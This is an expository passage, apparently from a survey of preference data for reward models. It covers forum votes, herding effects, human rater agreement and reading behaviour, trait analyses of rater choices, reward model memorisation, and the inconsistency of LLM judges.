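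| | What decides the label | Rule about posting time | The rice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT (2020) | More votes or replies, by a minimum margin | At most an hour apart | Excluded |
| Preference model pre-training on StackExchange (2021) | Rounded logarithm of votes, plus 1 for acceptance | None | Early reply wins, 7 to 4 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (2023) | Higher score | Preferred reply must be the later one | Excluded |
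| WorldPM (2025) | Net votes, plus 1 for acceptance | None described | Early reply wins, 120 to 15 |

Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million preference pairs from StackExchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the preferred text was a passage after an editor had undone suspected vandalism. They trained models on these pairs, then on small sets of examples for other tasks, including comparing summaries and judging the ethics of an action. Training on the web pairs first raised accuracy on these tasks, most of all when the sets were small. With 500 pairs for the new task, it helped only models above roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With 5,000 pairs, large models benefited less.

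Askell and colleagues labelled the winner of each pair "good" and the loser "bad", and trained a model to match each answer with the right label. Compared with training a model to rank the winner above the loser, this raised accuracy on new tasks by an average of about 5 percentage points after further training on 500 pairs from the new task, and 2 points after 5,000. They suspected that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking by votes when a new task ranks texts differently. They tested this idea with an arbitrary ranking of letter pairs. The more they scrambled the ranking used in the first stage of training, the more slowly models learned the final one, and after heavy scrambling models did worse than with no first stage. This fits the view that votes are more useful for identifying bad answers than for ordering acceptable ones.

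Training on comparisons alone also transferred poorly. Comparisons helped consistently only when the model was also trained to predict the text of the better answer. The researchers guessed that a model trained only on comparisons learns shortcuts, such as judging an answer by its length, that don't work elsewhere.

### WorldPM and the choice of forum

WorldPM tested how much this approach improves with more data and larger models. Wang and colleagues first compared three forums. For each one, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs and measured how often it picked the preferred response on tests unrelated to the forum, where guessing would score 50%.

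| Training pairs | People's choices on Chatbot Arena | Correct over incorrect answers | GPT-4's choices, with human checks | RewardBench, a mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% |

StackExchange data gave the best results on every test. On Chatbot Arena choices it even beat ArmoRM, a published reward model, which scored 60.2%. Mathematics answers alone did nearly as well as data from the whole network, so the researchers conclude that general preferences carry over between subjects. That seems right within StackExchange, but all its sites share a voting system and fairly strict moderation. The low scores for Reddit and Quora suggest that the kind of forum matters more than the subject.

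Wang and colleagues also checked whether a larger difference in votes gives a more reliable label. Models trained on pairs one or two votes apart matched 63.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices, and models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart matched 62.5%. Neither group was consistently better on the other tests. This could be because large leads come mainly from large audiences rather than strong preferences.

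Their argument that contradictory votes are not noise is weaker. They used an existing reward model to find StackExchange pairs where it disagreed with the voters, and trained new models on only those pairs. These models did far worse than chance on RewardBench, choosing the right response at most about 20% of the time. The researchers infer that the disagreements contain genuine, opposing preferences. But because the pairs were selected for disagreement, their labels are always the opposite of the reward model's choices. A model trained on them would learn to reverse the reward model's judgments even if the votes were random.

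### What improved with scale

For the main experiment, the researchers collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Most StackExchange questions have only one answer, so the pairs come from the minority of threads with several. The researchers tracked the loss on three kinds of test as training increased.

The first kind, called adversarial, pairs a good response with one that looks good but has a flaw, such as an inserted factual error or a polished answer to a different question. Loss on these tests followed a power law for models of every size, so each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same proportion. The second kind, called objective, uses questions in areas such as mathematics, programming and science that have checkable answers. The smallest model improved on none of these tests, the middle one improved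 a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and only the largest improved on all six. A model presumably has to be able to follow the answer to a hard question to recognise that it is correct, which would explain why the same votes helped the largest model on these tests but barely helped the smallest.

The third kind, called subjective, uses people's or AI systems' opinions about which response is better. The researchers took these from Chatbot Arena voters, from trained annotators for a dataset called HelpSteer2, and from GPT-4. More training didn't help here, as loss levelled off early and in some cases rose. Models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters did about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

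Training on fifteen million records of people's votes made a model much better at detecting errors but hardly better at predicting which response another group of people would choose.

### Length and style as an explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat results partly to style. Longer StackExchange answers tend to get more votes, perhaps because their writers put in more effort. The researchers split the pairs held back from training by whether the longer or shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter one had. It relied heavily on length but was already using other information, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% and 0%. With more training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. The model's choices were always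 more closely related to length than the votes were, but the gap shrank with more data and larger models.

The researchers think this made WorldPM look worse on subjective tests. If raters like long, heavily formatted responses and the model has learned to give less weight to length, it will mispredict some of their choices even if it has become better at assessing content. To check, they predicted each choice from both the gap between the model's scores and the differences between the responses in length, lists, headings and bold text, so that the influence of style no longer counted against the model.

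Some of the evidence supports them. The adjustment made a large difference for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4's choices, and the difference grew with training. With the adjustment, the largest model predicted people's choices better than the middle one did. In another test, WorldPM picked the best of 256 responses, and LLM judges (language models that compare responses in place of people) assessed its picks. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, the largest model's picks kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which has no such instruction, its picks were best after 600,000 pairs.

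But the explanation doesn't account for the central finding, because more training data brought no improvement on subjective tests even after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues call this an open question. The HelpSteer2 results are especially hard to explain this way, since they were just as flat and adjusting for style barely changed them. Overconfidence could also make the loss rise, because the loss is largest for confident mistakes. It seems unlikely to be the main cause, since the analysis also rescaled the model's scores to fit the choices.

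Raters and forum readers may be judging different things. One of the researchers' examples is a Chatbot Arena question about whether, if a divides b and c divides d, a + c must divide b + d. The voter chose a response that claimed to prove it over one that gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. WorldPM scored the correct response higher, which counted as an error because it disagreed with the voter. The researchers picked this example, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. On StackExchange, other users can point out such a mistake and vote the answer down, while a chatbot voter decides alone and may not notice it.

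### Gains after further training on comparisons

WorldPM was more useful as a starting point than as a finished predictor. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three existing sets of comparisons, with and without the StackExchange stage first. The smallest set, HelpSteer2, had about 7,000 comparisons, and the largest, RLHFlow, had about 800,000. The middle one, UltraFeedback, got its labels from GPT-4, although the researchers describe all three as human preference data. The table gives the style-adjusted accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model without and with the StackExchange stage.

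| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices on Chatbot Arena | 64.8% → 66.7% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Correct answers in mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Correct computer code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Avoiding harmful responses | 69.4% → 70.3% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

As in Askell and colleagues' experiments, forum votes helped most when there were few other comparisons. The gains were large for mathematics and code but small for predicting people's choices. The model predicted those choices better when trained on 800,000 comparisons alone than when trained on 15 million forum pairs and then 7,000 comparisons.

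This limits their value, because developers can now check many mathematical answers and programs automatically. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reward models matter most where no such check exists, and think progress there depends more on better ways of collecting judgments than on more forum data.

### Votes as evidence of community norms

People who vote on Reddit have usually chosen to join a particular community and know what it expects. A two-line joke can do well in a community for passing thoughts, but moderators would delete it from one where historians answer questions. Askell and colleagues' Reddit data came from dozens of communities, including Showerthoughts and AskHistorians, but the training text didn't name the community. The community was therefore part of the hidden context described in the earlier discussion of disagreement between raters.

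*ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies these differences directly. The researchers examined 13 Reddit communities concerned with gender, politics, science or finance, and trained models to predict how each community would receive a comment. They then used a language model to make comments more polite or more sarcastic, for example, and looked at how the predicted reception changed. Plotting predicted approval against the amount of a quality, such as politeness, gives what sociologists call a return potential curve. Its peak is the level that the community likes best.

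Rewriting comments to vary their politeness is better than comparing existing comments, because polite comments may also be better informed. But nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the curve shows only how a model's prediction changes. If the language model also makes comments longer or blander when it makes them more polite, part of the apparent effect of politeness comes from those changes.

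*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) collected preference pairs from many Reddit communities and trained language models to write responses with the community's name in the prompt. Responses fitted a community's preferences better when the model had its name, and got worse when the researchers substituted the name of a random community. Voters' preferences therefore depend partly on the community, and a reward model trained on pairs without community labels can only average over these differences.

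These findings are compatible with how easily preferences transferred between StackExchange sites. Programmers and mathematicians on that network both want correct answers, while members of two political communities on Reddit may have very little in common besides the website. Votes from any one forum therefore can't safely be described as a record of what people in general prefer.

### Herding

Even after accounting for time and community, a vote would be a poor record of a reader's own judgment if readers copied each other. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a social news website. Over five months, they randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments to receive a single artificial upvote, a single artificial downvote, or no artificial vote. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups can be attributed to the artificial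 vote.

The first person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and the final ratings of such comments were 25% higher on average. The artificial downvote had no such lasting effect, because other readers tended to correct it. The size of the herding effect depended on the topic.

An effect of this size can easily change a label. If two replies would have ended up with 12 and 14 votes, a lucky early upvote that raised the first by 25% would give it 15 and make it the preferred reply. Requiring the preferred reply to be the later one doesn't help, since the later reply can also get a lucky early upvote. Requiring a minimum margin would prevent many of these reversals. But Wang and colleagues found no general benefit from wider margins, so either herding reverses few labels on StackExchange or large models learn well in spite of it.

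### Votes compared with judgments

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compare votes with other measures of preference more directly than any other recent study. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They treat votes as a measure of engagement, not of preference, because exposure, timing, the author's reputation and the site's ranking algorithm all affect them. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the answers into four levels. Ranking within each question removes the effect of the question's popularity, but not the advantage of answering early.

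The researchers had a language model score answers for logic (claims and the support for them), affect (appeals to emotion and values) and expression (memorable or striking wording). In a sample of about 900 questions, expression had a correlation of about 0.2 with votes. Affect was barely correlated with votes, at less than 0.1, and logic was slightly negatively correlated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real engagement depends more on affect and expression. That ranking is correct, but their wording makes the relationships sound stronger than they are. Even a predictor that combined all their measures picked the most popular of four answers only 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

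When asked to write answers for each level of engagement, language models added much more explicit reasoning at the higher levels. Models also did poorly at predicting which real answers had been popular. Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.18 with the votes, Llama's had almost no correlation, and DeepSeek's and ChatGPT's had slightly negative correlations. An LLM judge may therefore agree with raters about model responses and still fail to predict what a forum will upvote.

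The researchers then showed 100 students pairs of answers, one from a forum and one from a model, with the votes, dates and authors hidden. They asked which answer looked human-written and which the student would rather "like or endorse". In only 7% of pairs did most students think the model's answer looked more human, but in 60% most students preferred it. Some qualities that help an answer succeed on a forum seem to matter less when two answers appear side by side. The students may have favoured thorough answers, which people scrolling through a thread have little time to read.

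The comparison doesn't show whether the votes were misleading. The students never chose between a popular and an unpopular forum answer, and if they had, they might have agreed with the voters. They also came from one university, and seeing both questions on the same page could have influenced their answers.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The algorithm chose posts that it predicted a user would like, share or reply to. The researchers compared these with the most recent posts from accounts the user followed, and asked users about both. The algorithm showed more posts that expressed anger or attacked a political opponent, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them.

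Twitter's engagement measures differ from net votes because forum users can vote a hostile reply down. The audit raises more concern about reply counts, which two of DialogRPT's three models use, because an infuriating comment can start a very long conversation. In the same audit, re-ranking the posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but would also have shown people more posts that agreed with their own political side.

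## Comparisons collected from human raters

Developers show human raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, a choice forum readers seldom have to make. Developers usually train reward models on these answers, which depend on who the raters are, what standard they apply and how much of each response they read.

### How developers collect comparisons

Large developers mostly buy comparisons from companies that recruit and manage raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a fairly small six-week contract worth about $500,000. The developer and the company agree on instructions, and the company then delivers a batch of comparisons each week. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hope the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

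Developers prefer comparisons of responses from the model they are training, or from a close relative, because models differ in how they write. Old datasets therefore become less useful, and outsiders see little of the new ones. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods its developers used to collect them.

The rater's screen typically shows the prompt, the two responses and a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to choose one response. Longer conversations usually continue from the chosen response, so a rater's first choice affects what they compare next.

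Developers often keep only the winner of each comparison and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had collected with a nine-point slider. Raters thought one summary was "definitely" better in 30% of the pairs and only "possibly" better in 26%. Training a reward model on the winners alone treats both groups alike.

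Ties are also informative, especially when two responses differ very little. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied where a chatbot should place an advertisement in its answer. They made four versions of each answer, with the advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it, and let raters choose version A, version B or a tie. To estimate how much raters liked each position, they used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

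P(A preferred) = v_A / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B))

P(tie) = ν√(v_A v_B) / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B))

Here v_A and v_B are the strengths of the two positions, and ν reflects how readily raters call a tie. If the strengths are 4 and 1 and ν is 0.5, raters choose A two times in three, choose B one time in six and call a tie one time in six. Raters who choose still favour A by four to one, as in the ordinary model. If both strengths are 1, ties rise to one in five. The researchers also multiplied the strength of whichever version appeared first by a constant, to separate a habit of picking the first version from a preference for its content.

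### Guidelines that set a standard and guidelines that ask for an opinion

Instructions for professional raters can be long documents that list priorities and difficult cases. Some give raters a standard to apply, for example that a correct answer is better than a friendlier one with a mistake. If two raters disagree when applying the standard, one of them has probably misapplied it, or it is unclear. Other instructions tell raters to choose the response they like better, in which case two raters may disagree without either having made a mistake.

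Ai and colleagues put both kinds of question to raters about the same pairs. For visibility, raters said which advertisement was easier to notice, and the guidelines described being noticeable as neither good nor bad. For helpfulness, they judged how well the rest of the answer served the user, ignoring any use the advertisement might have. Last, they chose the version they preferred, all things considered. Advertisements at the front scored high for visibility but low for overall preference. A dataset with a single label for "better" wouldn't show which of these judgments a rater had made.

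Guidelines also don't cover every quality of a text. In OpenAI's summary data, Hu and colleagues looked at qualities that the instructions didn't mention, including style and the use of complex words. Raters can respond to such qualities without breaking any rule, and a reward model will learn from their choices whether or not the developer wanted it to.

### Paid raters and volunteers

Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write their own prompts and vote by whatever standard they like. They can also vote for a tie. They know what they wanted from the prompt, which a paid rater often has to guess. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may miss a mistake that a specialist would catch.

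Raters may also reward a response for agreeing with them. Lambert reports that this is why researchers still debate whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses. Having someone else judge would reduce the problem but make live conversations impractical, since the writer would have to wait for that person's choice before continuing.

Researchers can select paid raters and test their attention, but raters paid by the task have a reason to hurry. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis which found that reports on major models almost stopped describing raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whose preferences a commercial reward model predicts.

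### How raters read before they choose

A label doesn't show whether the rater read both responses. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text except where the rater held the mouse, so they could record which words each person looked at and for how long. They recruited 300 native English speakers through the crowdworking site Prolific and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The 1,000 pairs came from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, and three people judged each pair.

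At the recorded speeds, a typical pair of responses took about a minute and a half to read. Raters seldom skipped the beginning of a response but skipped more words toward the end, particularly in the response they rejected. They seem to have often decided partway through. Lambert lists a related bias, in which the opening of a response has too much influence on the choice. A mistake in the last paragraph may therefore affect the choice less than the same mistake in the first.

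Raters re-read something in 54% of the comparisons. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% and to the rejected one in 25%. Most of those who re-read anything finished by reading the response they chose, perhaps as a final check.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two responses and read slightly more slowly. A difficult pair could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement, so these results don't show that re-reading improves judgment. Raters read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed or not. Skipping may do no harm, or people who skip the same closing paragraphs may miss the same mistakes.

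Using the mouse also made reading slower and less natural, and several participants in a pilot study complained about this. Ordinary raters may skip less than the tracked raters did because reading takes them less effort, or they may skip more because nobody is tracking them.

### How often raters agree

De Langis and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like the kappa used for moral labels, is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance. Their raters' alpha was 0.25, which, with two responses in random order, corresponds to about 62% of pairs of raters making the same choice. By the calculation in the section on scores, the highest possible accuracy for a predictor that knows nothing about the rater is then between 62% and 75%.

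Other measurements vary widely. The highest in the table below comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 graduate students compared responses to a sample of 50 questions. Each question had six responses, which came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the hard set.

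| Comparisons | Whose judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | Anthropic's team and its raters | 63% |
| A sample of the same data | Prolific raters and the original labels | 59% |
| MT-Bench, as cited by Feng and colleagues | Human raters | 63% |
| AlpacaFarm, as cited by Feng and colleagues | Human raters | 66% |
| Responses from six unequal models | Pairs of graduate students | 86% |
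| Responses from one model | Pairs of graduate students | 67% |

The students disagreed more than twice as often when the responses came from a single model. They also took longer, averaging 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3. Like the accuracy ceiling, agreement depends on which pairs researchers choose. Developers who train a policy mostly need these harder comparisons, since their reward model has to rank responses from the same policy.

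### One rater's consistency

Feng and colleagues present the students' results as a measure of human consistency and report the same measure for language models. They collected two judgments for every pair of responses, one with each response shown first, and counted how often the winner changed. The students' choice of winner changed in 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones.

But the two judgments always came from different students. The researchers sensibly did this so that nobody could repeat an answer from memory, but it means the result measures disagreement between people. Two students with firm and opposite tastes would count as inconsistent even if neither changed their mind. Changing the order of the responses may also have added some reversals, though de Langis and colleagues found no general tendency among their raters to choose the first or second response.

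A second measure has the same limitation. Six responses make 15 pairs, or 30 judgments when each pair is shown in both orders. The researchers counted how many of these judgments would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking. On the hard set, the students' judgments needed 6.5 changes per question. About five of these come from pairs where the two students disagreed, since at least one judgment in each such pair must change. On the easy set, such pairs account for nearly all of the 2.2 changes, so circular preferences seem to have added little there.

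As the section on scores explained, measuring a rater's consistency requires asking them the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer.

### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and colleagues distinguish errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from "human label variation", where people have legitimate reasons to differ. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but even careful raters will still differ if, for example, one puts accuracy first and another values a short answer.

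Xu and colleagues cite a study by Michael Zhang and colleagues of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should publish each rater's label instead of an average or a majority label. HelpSteer2's developers at first released only the raters' average scores and later released the individual ones.

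Publishing individual labels loses no information, since anyone can still average them, but treating every disagreement as a difference in values is riskier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that variation is hard to tell from error in practice, and some disagreement seems to be neither. Raters who go back and forth between two nearly equal responses may have no settled preference to report. The graduate students' results suggest that this indecision may account for a large part of the disagreement about similar responses. If they had disagreed mainly because of their values, they should also have disagreed often about responses from six different models, which vary much more in content and style.

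### Named traits that predict a choice

Researchers can find out what raters reward by listing traits that might matter, marking which response in each pair has more of each, and testing which traits go with winning. Hu and colleagues did this for OpenAI's summaries. They had GPT-4 check each summary for traits such as fluency, invented facts and off-topic material, and sorted the summaries into four groups by length. They then treated each trait as a player in a tournament. If a long, accurate summary beat a short one with an invented fact, "long" and "accurate" each counted as beating both "short" and "one invented fact".

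The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strength of each trait from these results. The traits raters liked most varied more between types of text than the ones they liked least, which were being too brief, straying from the subject and containing invented facts. The method gives every trait of the winning summary equal credit, which the researchers call a strong assumption. If accurate summaries also tend to be long, length will seem to matter even if raters care only about accuracy.

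In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) test each trait separately and compare results across datasets. They use Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which response in each pair shows more of a trait, such as politeness, or that neither does.

- Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picks one response as having more of the trait.
- Kappa measures how often that response is also the one the rater preferred, beyond chance. If the rater prefers it in a share p of these pairs, kappa is 2p − 1.
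- Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance.

Suppose the responses differ in politeness in 40% of pairs, and raters choose the politer one in 75% of those. Relevance is 0.4 and kappa is 0.5, so strength, their product, is 0.2. If the responses instead differ in all pairs and raters choose the politer one 60% of the time, relevance is 1 and kappa is 0.2, so strength is again 0.2. Politeness differs less often in the first case, but it matters more to raters when it does.

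Strength also determines how accurately a trait predicts preferences. Someone who picks the response with more of the trait, and guesses when the responses don't differ in it, will be right for 0.5 + strength / 2 of the pairs, which is 60% in both examples.

The table shows strengths for 10,000 English conversations collected from Chatbot Arena in mid-2024 and for 10,000 pairs from MultiPref. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every MultiPref pair. The two values in a cell are for separate sets of human labels.

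| The response that... | Arena voters | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo on MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Picking the more verbose response would therefore predict 58% of Arena votes and more than 68% of the non-experts' choices. The experts chose the more verbose response somewhat less often than the non-experts, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it slightly more often than either group. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo, and to a lesser extent the non-experts, may use simpler rules. Comparing these groups within MultiPref is fair because they all judged the same pairs. The difference between MultiPref and Arena is weaker evidence about how paid raters differ from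 volunteers, because the prompts and the competing models were also different.

Arena voters also favoured responses that Gemini labelled as more factually correct (0.11) and more confident (0.10), and disliked refusals (−0.05). Refusals are probably rare, which limits the last figure, because a trait that appears in 5% of pairs can't have a strength beyond 0.05 in either direction. Voters may dislike refusals strongly when they see them, but only separate figures for relevance and kappa would show this.

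PRISM raters and Arena voters both preferred long, confident and factually correct responses, but PRISM raters preferred more polite and less casual language. This difference could just as easily come from the topics as from the raters, because many PRISM conversations are about values or controversial subjects.

These are correlations, as Findeis and colleagues point out. Gemini's judgment of factual correctness is a particular problem, since Gemini may itself rate a detailed response as correct when it is not. Developers can still use such patterns, whatever their cause. Findeis and colleagues found that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tested on Chatbot Arena was more verbose than the public release (strength 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95).

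### Features learned from the data

A list of traits can contain only what somebody thought of. Researchers can instead have a program find the features, often with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

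*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such features into a reward model. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature based on the texts that activated it. The researchers then sorted the features by whether they were associated with responses that people preferred or rejected. One feature associated with preferred responses was active for calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another for privacy, respect and responsible communication.

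Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the pairs instead. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), they train sparse autoencoders on the difference between the numerical representations of the two responses. The features then reflect how the responses differ, because anything the two have in common largely cancels out.

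Learned features can reveal a preference that nobody expected, but the description of such a feature is still a guess. A feature that GPT-4o labels "ethical considerations" might instead respond to long sentences with many qualifications. To check, researchers could write pairs of responses that differ only in the described quality and see whether it affects which response people choose.

### Tests on pairs the predictor has not seen

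A reward model can memorise its training pairs, so researchers measure its accuracy on pairs they held back from training. If comparisons about one advertisement appeared in both the training and test sets, a model could learn the right position for that advertisement in training and repeat it in the test. Ai and colleagues therefore kept all comparisons from the same conversation in the same set.

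Verhoeven and colleagues directly measured how much training on a pair of responses changes a reward model's prediction for that pair. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, another public dataset of people's choices between responses. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a reward model with about a billion parameters on different selections of the data. They divided the data by user, so that a copy never trained on other choices by the people it was tested on. Each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from that of the other five. If the 20 gave the chosen response a 90% chance on average and the other five gave it 60%, the pair's memorisation score would be the difference, 0.30.

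In PRISM, the best predictor of a reward model's success was which language models had written the responses. The reward models had learned to favour the style of models that people usually preferred. They did badly on unseen pairs where such a model lost, but much better on pairs of this kind that they had trained on. This shortcut raises scores on a held-out test with the same 21 language models, but would be of little use with a new model whose style the reward model was not trained on.

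The reward models also made very confident predictions on training pairs where the person strongly preferred one response, but they were hardly better than usual at recognising strong preferences in new pairs. This is partly by design for PRISM, where training used the size of the preference, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward model didn't receive that information directly. On unseen pairs in both datasets, the models relied too much on simple signs, such as length and whether a response did what the user asked.

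### Benchmarks with right answers and benchmarks of choices

Many reward model benchmarks, such as WorldPM's objective tests, judge responses by checkable answers instead of raters' choices. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A poem that follows the rule counts as better than one that breaks it, even if a reader might prefer the second. RewardBench 2 tests reward models in categories that include factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus.

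A predictor can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other, as WorldPM did. Part of the gap arises because raters disagree with each other, which limits how accurately their choices can be predicted but doesn't limit accuracy on checkable answers. Raters also favour long, formatted responses and overlook some mistakes, which can widen the gap.

The first kind of test is therefore more useful to a developer who wants correct answers, and the second to one who wants to know which response users will pick. Averaging the results of the two tests would obscure the result of each.

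### LLM judges as rival predictors

LLM judges are an alternative to reward models and cost far less than human raters. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run of their test costs less than $7 in computing, compared with about $82,000 for human labour. But a judge's answer can change even when the responses are the same.

Ai and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on their advertising data: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. They swapped the order of the two versions and counted how often a judge failed to swap its answer. This happened in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the most stable judge. Most of these models are recent and strong, so the problem isn't limited to outdated ones. However, the two versions differed only in where the advertisement appeared, so they were unusually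 difficult to compare.

Feng and colleagues' results show how much the difficulty matters. They tested thirteen judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-Chat, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, three Qwen3 models, three DeepSeek models and Llama 3.1 8B. For some of these judges, the table gives the share of pairs in which the order changed the verdict.

| Judge | Responses from six unequal models | Responses from one model |
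|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10% | 33% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |

According to the paper's summary, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. The students' 33% on the hard set comes from comparing one person with another, so it doesn't mean that people are less consistent than Gemini.

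Judges also vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. For a task with exactly that rate and no ties, two runs would produce different winners about 24% of the time. Both judges were almost perfectly consistent on many tasks, but their verdicts were close to evenly split on a few.

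These figures come from two small, older models and from pairs that Yagubyan chose because both responses were good. The order of the responses also varied between runs, which probably caused some of the changes. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini favoured the first response in 21 of the 29 tasks. But the paper uses the label "A" both for the response shown first and for one particular response in each pair, so the result could partly reflect a real preference for that response.

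In Feng and colleagues' study, reversals fell by 16% when judges first wrote down criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair. Combining the verdicts of three different models helped slightly, but having copies of one model debate the answer usually made the results worse. Repeating a comparison can remove random variation, but not a bias that the judge shows every time. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability.

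A judge can be consistent without predicting people's preferences well. For example, a judge that always chose the longer response would never reverse itself. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent judges made fewer errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but this result links consistency to correct answers, not to people's preferences.

The advertising study tests more directly how well model judges match people's tastes. The eight judges matched between 44% and 50% of the raters' answers, where guessing among A, B and a tie would match about 33%. Their preferences also differed systematically from the raters'. Raters liked an unmarked advertisement best late in the answer, and one marked as sponsored best after the answer. Nearly all of the judges favoured the end in both cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured it much more strongly than people did.

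Ai and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, on part of the human comparisons. On unseen conversations, its accuracy rose from 37% to 56% for unmarked advertisements and from 40% to 51% for marked ones, higher than the accuracy of any of the eight judges. It is unclear how close these results are to the best possible, because the dataset has only one human answer to each question about each pair, so it can't be used to measure how often raters would agree.

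## What users of deployed chatbots do after an answer

Raters compare responses at the request of a developer or website, but someone using a chatbot for their own purposes usually sees only one. They then copy it, correct it, complain about it, ask for something else or leave. Companies log much of this behaviour, and researchers use the logs to infer which responses people prefer. Except for ratings that the chatbot requests, this behaviour is implicit feedback, which may reveal a preference without anyone asking for it.

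### What each signal assumes

Users judge a response directly when they click thumbs-down, whereas a mouse pointer resting on a paragraph is at most a clue to what they think of it. The table lists the main signals, starting with the most direct.

| Signal | What the user does | What must be true for it to show a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Clicks a button under the response | The click is about the response and not the topic or the user's mood |
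| Edits | Rewrites part of the response | The user found the original worse, and didn't just have new information or another use for it |
| Complaints and corrections | Says in the next message what is wrong | The user still wants what they first asked for |
| Rephrased requests | Asks again in other words | The response was at fault, not the original wording |
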